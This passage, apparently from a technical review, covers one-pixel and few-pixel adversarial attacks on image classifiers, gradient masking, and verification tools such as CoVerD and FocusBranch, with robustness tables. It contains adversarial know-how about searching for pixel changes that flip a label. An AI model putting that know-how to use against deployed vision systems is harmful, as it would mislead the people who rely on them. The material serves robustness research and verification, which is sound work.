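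Even when the output set is computed exactly, applying softmax to it can reintroduce saturation. With logits as large as those at T = 100, nearly every segment would have a length close to 0, or close to √2 if the two plotted classes changed places. The distilled network's reported mean length of 0.034 would then imply a standard deviation of about 0.22, but the reported standard deviation is 0.025. Yang and colleagues therefore probably used a different normalisation or a much lower temperature.

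### Where gradients can return

The fast method of Yang and colleagues ranks neurons by their gradient at the original image, so a ReLU that is off there ranks last, even if it switches on elsewhere in the input set and causes the largest drop.

Distillation preserves this ranking of neurons if the gradients come from the logits and are all enlarged by the same factor. If the gradients come from the softmax output, most could round to zero, which would make the ranking arbitrary. In both cases, any missed outputs make the network look more robust than it is, as a failed attack does.

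The choice of pixel matters even if the set is exact. Suppose a network has two pixels, x and y, and the margin

m = 1 − 2·ReLU(x − 0.2) + 4·ReLU(x − 0.6) − 0.1y

with x = 0.1 and y = 0 in the original image. The gradient is 0 for x and −0.1 for y, so a gradient ranking selects y. The exact reachable set for y then gives a largest drop of 0.1, although changing x can lower the margin by 0.8.

Yang and colleagues probably used a shortcut to find the most sensitive pixel of each image. The shortcut most likely relied on gradients, because the fast method already computes them. If so, gradient masking could affect the comparison.

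The likely bias would favour distillation, which has the clearest history of masking among the defences compared. The distilled network's segments were only 15% shorter than the undefended network's, so even a small bias could account for its advantage. The much larger difference for PGD training is harder to explain this way, because Athalye and colleagues found no sign of masking in it.

### Testing every pixel

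Testing every pixel avoids using gradients to choose the pixel, but the fast method still uses them to rank neurons. Running the network on every stored colour avoids gradients altogether. At ε = 0.02, covering every pixel of a CIFAR-10 image requires at most about 1.36 million altered images. A graphics processor that classifies 10,000 of these per second would finish in a little over two minutes.

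If the pixel may take any colour, the number of altered images rises to about 17 billion, which would take 20 days to test at the same speed. A grid of nine values per channel needs only about 750,000. The grid gives a lower bound on each drop, because the worst colour may lie between grid points, but gradient masking cannot affect which colours are tested.

A small sample would be enough to check the shortcut. At ε = 0.02, testing every colour of every pixel in ten images on each of the four networks would take about an hour and a half. This would show how often the chosen pixel was the most sensitive one, and whether the shortcut worked worse on the distilled network than on the others.

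## What one pixel says about several pixels and other changes

Take a network with two grey pixels, x₁ and x₂, and the margin

1 − 2·ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

In the original image, both pixels are 0. Raising either one alone to 1 brings the value inside the ReLU only to 0, so the margin stays at 1 and the largest margin drop is 0 for each pixel. Raising both to 1 lowers the margin to −1 and changes the label. Therefore, even exact results for all single-pixel changes do not bound the effect of changing two pixels together.

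If no change to two pixels can cause an error, no change to just one of them can either, because the set of two-pixel changes includes the single-pixel ones. If the margin were linear over the whole range of both pixels, the drop from changing both would equal the sum of the drops from changing each alone. In the example it isn't linear, because the ReLU switches on only when the two values add up to more than 1, which never happens while one of them is 0.

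### Covering billions of pixel sets

To prove that no change to t pixels causes an error, a verifier has to rule out errors for every set of t pixels. An MNIST image has 784 sets of one pixel, 306,936 of two, about 80 million of three and about 16 billion of four. At 16 milliseconds per set, checking all the sets of four would take one graphics processor about eight years.

Calzone, a verifier from 2023, checks larger sets instead. If a network keeps its label whatever values 30 particular pixels take, it also keeps it for each of the 27,405 sets of four among them. Calzone therefore needs only a collection of large sets, called blocks, in which every set of t pixels lies inside at least one block. Mathematicians call such a collection a covering design. A small example is the Fano plane, which has seven points, here called A to G, and seven blocks of three:

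ABC, ADF, AEG, BDG, BEF, CDE, CFG

Each of the 21 pairs of points lies in one of these blocks, so seven checks do the work of 21.

Calzone passes each block to GPUPoly, a fast verifier that uses linear bounds. If GPUPoly cannot prove a block safe, Calzone divides it into smaller blocks that still cover every set of t pixels in it, or sends it to an exact solver if it has only t pixels. Larger blocks mean fewer checks, but GPUPoly fails on them more often. Calzone therefore first tests random blocks of each size and chooses the sizes with the lowest predicted running time.

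Shapira, Wiesel and colleagues (2024), in *Boosting Few-Pixel Robustness Verification via Covering Verification Designs*, found that Calzone's coverings were on average 4 times as large as the best general lower bound for four pixels, and 8.4 times as large for five. Finite geometry provides much smaller coverings, but only for certain numbers of points, and none of them suits an image of 784 pixels. Their tool, CoVerD, starts with a geometric covering that has more points than the image has pixels and deletes the surplus. For example, deleting E, F and G from the Fano plane leaves ABC, AD, A, BD, B, CD and C, which still cover every pair of the remaining four points.

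For one MNIST image and t = 4, CoVerD could use either 137,561 blocks averaging 41 pixels or 292,561 blocks averaging 34 pixels. GPUPoly succeeded on 66% of the sampled blocks of 41 pixels and 94% of those of 34 pixels, so CoVerD selected the smaller blocks. The proof took 23.5 minutes on eight graphics processors and required 659,326 calls to GPUPoly, about one for every 24,000 sets of four pixels.

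On average, CoVerD proved images robust to four-pixel changes 2.8 times as fast as Calzone, and to five-pixel changes 5.1 times as fast. It also proved some images robust to six-pixel changes within 42 minutes. It finished 73% of a harder set of five- and six-pixel tests within five hours.

### The largest contributions

GPUPoly treats all the pixels in a block as free to change at once, although only t of them may. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen (2025), in *Tight Robustness Certification Through the Convex Hull of ℓ0 Attacks*, replace this with a calculation that respects the limit. It rests on a rule for the minimum of a linear function g, such as a linear lower bound on the margin. Let wᵢ be the weight of pixel i and x the original image. For any other image y,

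g(y) = g(x) + Σ wᵢ(yᵢ − xᵢ)

An unchanged pixel adds nothing to the sum. If pixel i may take any value from aᵢ to bᵢ, the lowest amount it can add is

dᵢ = min( wᵢ(aᵢ − xᵢ), wᵢ(bᵢ − xᵢ) )

which is never above 0. At most t pixels change, and each can reach its lowest amount independently of the others. The minimum of g is therefore g(x) plus the t lowest values of dᵢ. For a colour pixel, dᵢ is the sum of the lowest amounts for its three channels. Earlier work had used the rule only for grey images with values between 0 and 1.

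Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen illustrate the rule with the function 2y₁ − 3y₂ + 7y₃ at the input (−0.3, 0, 0.65), where each value may range from −1 to 1. The function starts at 3.95, and changing y₁, y₂ or y₃ alone can lower it by at most 1.4, 3 or 11.55, respectively. Its minimum is therefore −7.6 if one value may change, −10.6 if two may and −12 if all three may. In the small network that contains this function, the rule for two changes gives a lower bound of 0.05 on the output, which proves the desired property that the output is never negative. Letting all three values change gives a lower bound of −1, which is too low to prove the property.

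The rule also distinguishes one-pixel changes from two-pixel changes in the opening example. With t = 1, the input to the ReLU ranges from −1 to 0, so the ReLU outputs 0 and the lower bound on the margin is 1, which is exact. With t = 2, the input ranges from −1 to 1. The usual upper line for the ReLU gives the lower bound 1 − x₁ − x₂ for the margin, and its minimum, −1, is also exact. A method that lets both pixels vary gives −1 in both cases, which is a false alarm when only one pixel may change.

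The set of images with at most t changed pixels is not convex. For two grey pixels at 0.5 and t = 1, the set is a cross, and its convex hull, the smallest convex set containing it, is a diamond. In general, the hull is the part of the full range of images that lies inside a stretched L1 ball, which limits the total size of all changes. A linear function has the same minimum on the hull as on the original set, so the rule is also exact for the hull. With this calculation, CoVerD ran 1.24 to 7.07 times as fast on its hardest tests, with a geometric mean of 3.16.

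With t = 1, the rule bounds the largest margin drop over all pixels in a single calculation, which would take far less computation than analysing 1,024 pixels separately. But the linear bounds on each ReLU must then hold for a change to any pixel, which makes them loose. On a fully connected MNIST network, Calzone had shown that 97 of the first 100 test images withstand every one-pixel change, and the rule alone proved this for 94 of them. It proved 36 of 95 on a small convolutional MNIST network and none of 61 on a CIFAR-10 network trained with PGD.

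The CIFAR-10 count of 61 is an exact single-pixel robust accuracy, covering every pixel and every valid colour. The network classified 70 of the 100 images correctly, so changing one pixel could cause an error in nine of those 70 (13%).

### From one pixel to six

*FocusBranch* (Deng, He and colleagues, 2026) extends this approach by splitting the problem by which pixels change. If five pixels may change, the tool can test all the changes that include a particular pixel together, using that pixel's contribution and the four largest contributions from the others. If the bound proves these changes safe, no set containing that pixel needs another check. Otherwise, the tool fixes a second pixel and repeats the test. It can also start from large blocks, as CoVerD does, and it samples both kinds of split to predict which will be faster.

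Deng and colleagues allowed up to 30 minutes per image and left out images with an already known error. For five-pixel changes, FocusBranch proved 641 of 740 cases, while CoVerD proved 375 with the contribution rule and 100 without it. The share of cases FocusBranch proved fell from 87% with five pixels to 57% with six.

These results cover the same networks for changes of one to six pixels. The table gives the number of images, out of 100, whose classification stays the same under every change to the stated number of pixels. The counts for one pixel come from Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen, the others from Deng and colleagues. The two papers name the networks differently, but their counts of correctly classified images match, so the images are almost certainly the same. In a range, the lower number counts the images with a proof, and the upper number counts all images except those with a known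 error.

| Network | Correct | 1 pixel | 3 pixels | 4 pixels | 5 pixels | 6 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, small | 98 | 95 | 87 | 81 | 69–73 | 49–64 |
| MNIST, small, PGD | 94 | 93 | 84 | 74 | 67 | 55–62 |
| MNIST, medium, PGD | 99 | 94 | 90 | 85 | 72–76 | 41–68 |
| Fashion-MNIST, small, PGD | 83 | 75 | 66 | 58 | 34–49 | 18–45 |
| Fashion-MNIST, medium, PGD | 86 | 83 | 68 | 54–60 | 32–54 | 4–47 |

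On the medium network for Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of grey clothing images, changing one pixel could cause an error in 3% of the correctly classified images, compared with 10% on the small network. With three pixels, the shares were 21% and 20%, so the medium network's advantage disappeared. The small MNIST networks show a similar pattern. With one pixel, one image failed on the PGD-trained network and three on the other, but with three pixels, 10 and 11 failed. With so few failures, the one-pixel differences may be partly chance, which is another reason not to predict the effect of several pixels from them.

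The proofs still cover only small networks. On CIFAR-10, Deng and colleagues tested only three-pixel changes, which involve nine input values. They proved four of the five cases they tried, on a network with 4,852 neurons. Colour images are much harder to verify, judging by Shapira and colleagues' results for robust images and three pixels. CoVerD called GPUPoly about 9,900 times on average for the small PGD-trained MNIST network and 5.8 million times for its CIFAR-10 counterpart, although a CIFAR-10 image has only 2.2 times as many sets of three pixels as an MNIST image.

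### Adding pixels one at a time

A search for errors doesn't need to cover every set of pixels. Yang and colleagues used their fast method to build up a change pixel by pixel. They computed a reachable set for one pixel with ε = 1, chose a colour from it that brought the output closer to the decision boundary, kept that colour and went on to the next pixel. The search ended when the label changed or time ran out.

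Yang and colleagues tried this on 400 correctly classified CIFAR-10 images and on 200 ImageNet images classified by VGG16. Changing a small number of pixels was enough for the CIFAR-10 images, but the ImageNet images required more. They attribute this to the larger images and the deeper network, both of which reduce the influence of one pixel. One pixel makes up about 0.1% of a CIFAR-10 image and 0.002% of a 224 × 224 image. However, the experiment changed the image size, the network and the classes together, so we cannot tell from it which mattered most.

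Part of the difference may also come from the search. The fast method takes about 12 times as long per pixel on VGG16, so the search could examine far fewer pixels there under the same time limit. The number of pixels the search changed is only an upper bound on the number needed. In the opening example, changing the first pixel doesn't bring the output any closer to the boundary, so the search would have no basis for choosing x₁ = 1 over x₁ = 0, and it would miss the error if it left the pixel at 0.

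### Robustness to other kinds of change

A guarantee for one set of changes also holds for any set contained in it. A network that withstands every L∞ change of up to 8/255 therefore withstands every single-pixel change with ε = 8/255. It may still fail when one pixel can take any colour, because a channel can move about 32 times as far.

Changing one pixel and changing every value slightly can have very different effects on a linear margin. Suppose a CIFAR-10 image has a margin of 1, which falls by 0.05 for each unit increase in any of the image's 3,072 values. Changing one pixel can then lower the margin by at most 0.15, but raising every value by 8/255, if each has room to rise that far, lowers it by 4.8. If the margin instead depends on a single value with a slope of −2, changing that value can lower it by up to 2, while an L∞ change of 8/255 can lower it by only 0.06. Training against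 one kind of change does not directly penalize vulnerability to the other.

*Sparse-PGD* (2024) measures how well several kinds of training transfer to changes to 20 pixels, about 2% of a CIFAR-10 image. The changed pixels may take any colour. The last column gives robust accuracy under sparse-AutoAttack, a combination of two gradient-based attacks and a random search.

| Changes used in training | Networks | Accuracy on unaltered images | Robust accuracy, 20 pixels |
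|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 93.9% | 0.0% |
| L∞, up to 8/255 | 4 | 84.6–92.4% | 5.3–6.7% |
| L2, up to 0.5 | 4 | 89.8–95.2% | 4.9–14.1% |
| L1, up to 12 | 2 | 76.2–80.7% | 16.8–16.9% |
| 20-pixel changes, with TRADES | 1 | 89.8% | 61.7% |

L∞ training thus helped very little. L1 training did better, which *Sparse-PGD* explains by the close relation between L1 and L0 changes, a relation that also appears in the convex hull. A change to one colour pixel has an L1 size of at most 3, so an L1 bound of 12 includes every change to four pixels. These rates are for changes to 20 pixels, and a network that fails there may still withstand a change to one. However, Kotyan and Vargas also found no clear benefit from L∞ training against one-pixel attacks.

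The robust accuracy of 61.7% in the last row is an upper estimate. On that network, the two gradient attacks left 81.7% and 84.6% of the images correctly classified, while Sparse-RS, the random search, left 61.8%. *Sparse-PGD* describes such results as gradient masking and reports it for many attacks that change few pixels. A gradient attack has to cut its change back to 20 pixels after each step, which often takes the change far from the direction of the gradient.

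According to *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026), Sparse-AutoAttack was still the standard test in late 2026. The paper describes every attack of this kind as a local search for the pixels to change and their new values. Its own attack uses the gradient to propose changes but accepts them only if they raise the loss.

Robustness to scattered pixels doesn't fully carry over to pixels that lie together. The network that kept 61.7% under 20-pixel changes kept only 26.7% when the attack could replace one 5 × 5 patch. Training on such patches raised the second figure to 55.9%. The comparison isn't exact, because a patch has 25 pixels rather than 20, but the patch attack has far fewer choices of where to put them.

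The size of each change matters too. *Sparse-PGD* tested an undefended ImageNet-100 network against an attack that could alter a circular mark of 208 pixels. Robust accuracy was 44.2% when changes were limited to 8/255 and 8.8% when the limit was 64/255.

### Training against several kinds of change

The obvious remedy is to train on more than one kind of change. In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, Tramèr and Boneh (2019) run a separate attack for each kind and train on either the most damaging result for each image or all the results. Their networks came closer to being robust to several kinds at once, but did not match the specialised defences on more than one kind. They therefore describe a clear trade-off between the kinds of robustness. On MNIST, their training also led to gradient masking, so robustness to several kinds of change remained an open problem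 even on that simple dataset.

Training time grows in proportion to the number of kinds of change. *Learning to Generate Noise for Multi-Attack Robustness* (2020) proposes reducing this time with stochastic training that covers every kind over time without using them all on each image. It compares the failure of ordinary adversarial training on unfamiliar changes to overfitting, where a network fits its training examples too closely.

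A defence could improve robustness to single-pixel changes while reducing robustness to small changes across the whole image, which supports Kotyan and Vargas's advice to test every defence against both.

### From tested images to new ones

An exact reachable set describes one image. In *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness*, Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen (2024) point out that proofs for any number of images don't imply that the network is robust on another. No useful network can keep its label under every change to every input, because some inputs lie next to a decision boundary. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen therefore look for the smallest margin δ such that the network keeps its label on every input whose margin before the change is at least δ.

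The example network with zB = 0.3 makes errors when the pixel lies between 0.55 and 0.65. With ε = 0.3, the pixel can reach that interval only if it starts between 0.25 and 0.95. All the correctly classified images in this range have a margin below 0.6, so any image with a margin of 0.6 or more is guaranteed to be safe, even if it hasn't been tested.

VHAGaR computes lower and upper bounds on δ for small networks. After three hours, the bounds were 1.9 apart on average, compared with 154.7 for an earlier verifier. The tool handles L∞ changes and six other kinds, such as a change in brightness or a black square over part of the image. It doesn't support changing one pixel to any colour, although the definition would allow it. The guarantee also covers inputs that are meaningless noise, so δ may be higher than needed for real photographs.

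A weaker but more practical guarantee uses statistics. If someone draws N test images at random, Hoeffding's inequality limits how far the measured share of robust images is likely to lie from the true share:

probability of an error larger than e ≤ 2·exp(−2Ne²)

For 100 images and 95% confidence, the margin of error e is 0.136. If the first 100 test images can be treated as a random sample, the measured single-pixel robust accuracy of 61% on CIFAR-10 implies a true value between about 47% and 75%. With 10,000 images, the margin of error would shrink to 1.4 percentage points.

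The result applies only to new images from the same source, so it would not cover photographs from another camera, for example. In *Certifying Global Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) make the source explicit by drawing their samples from a program that generates random images of each class. They also allow a stated share of errors among the inputs near each image, which can hide a worst case. In the opening example, one eighth of all settings of the two pixels cause an error, so a tolerance of 20% would count that image as robust.

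### Vision transformers and vision-language models

Yang and colleagues and Ruan and colleagues both used convolutional networks in their single-pixel experiments. A vision transformer divides the image into patches, turns each patch into a list of numbers called a token, and repeatedly mixes the tokens through attention. Changing one pixel at first affects only the token of its patch, or a few tokens if the patches overlap, but attention can spread the effect to all of them. Attention multiplies values that depend on the image and applies softmax, so the network lacks the linear regions that the exact method relies on.

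*A Comprehensive Review of One-Pixel Attack* found that none of the 32 studies it reviewed had measured whether dividing an image into patches protects a transformer against one-pixel changes. Patches might make a transformer more robust, or they might only change which pixels are vulnerable. The review recommends attacking transformers and convolutional networks under the same conditions.

*Empirical evaluation of the Frank-Wolfe methods for constructing white-box adversarial attacks* (2025) includes a related test on a vision transformer for CIFAR-10. A one-step attack changed one of the 150,528 input values by up to 64/255, and accuracy fell only from 97.28% to 97.23%. This is weak evidence of robustness, because the attack used one gradient step to pick a value and did not try the others. There is also reason to doubt the experiment's settings, because PGD changed about 36,000 values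 without lowering accuracy, while a simpler one-step attack on every value reduced it to 12.67%.

There appears to be no single-pixel reachability analysis of vision-language models, which answer questions about images in text. These models often have no fixed list of classes, so a test would need to fix the question and the permitted answers before it could compute a margin. Running the model on every stored colour at each pixel would then work for any architecture. With ε = 8/255, a 224 × 224 image has up to 247 million single-pixel variants. Testing them all would take about seven hours at 10,000 images per second, but more than nine months at ten per second.
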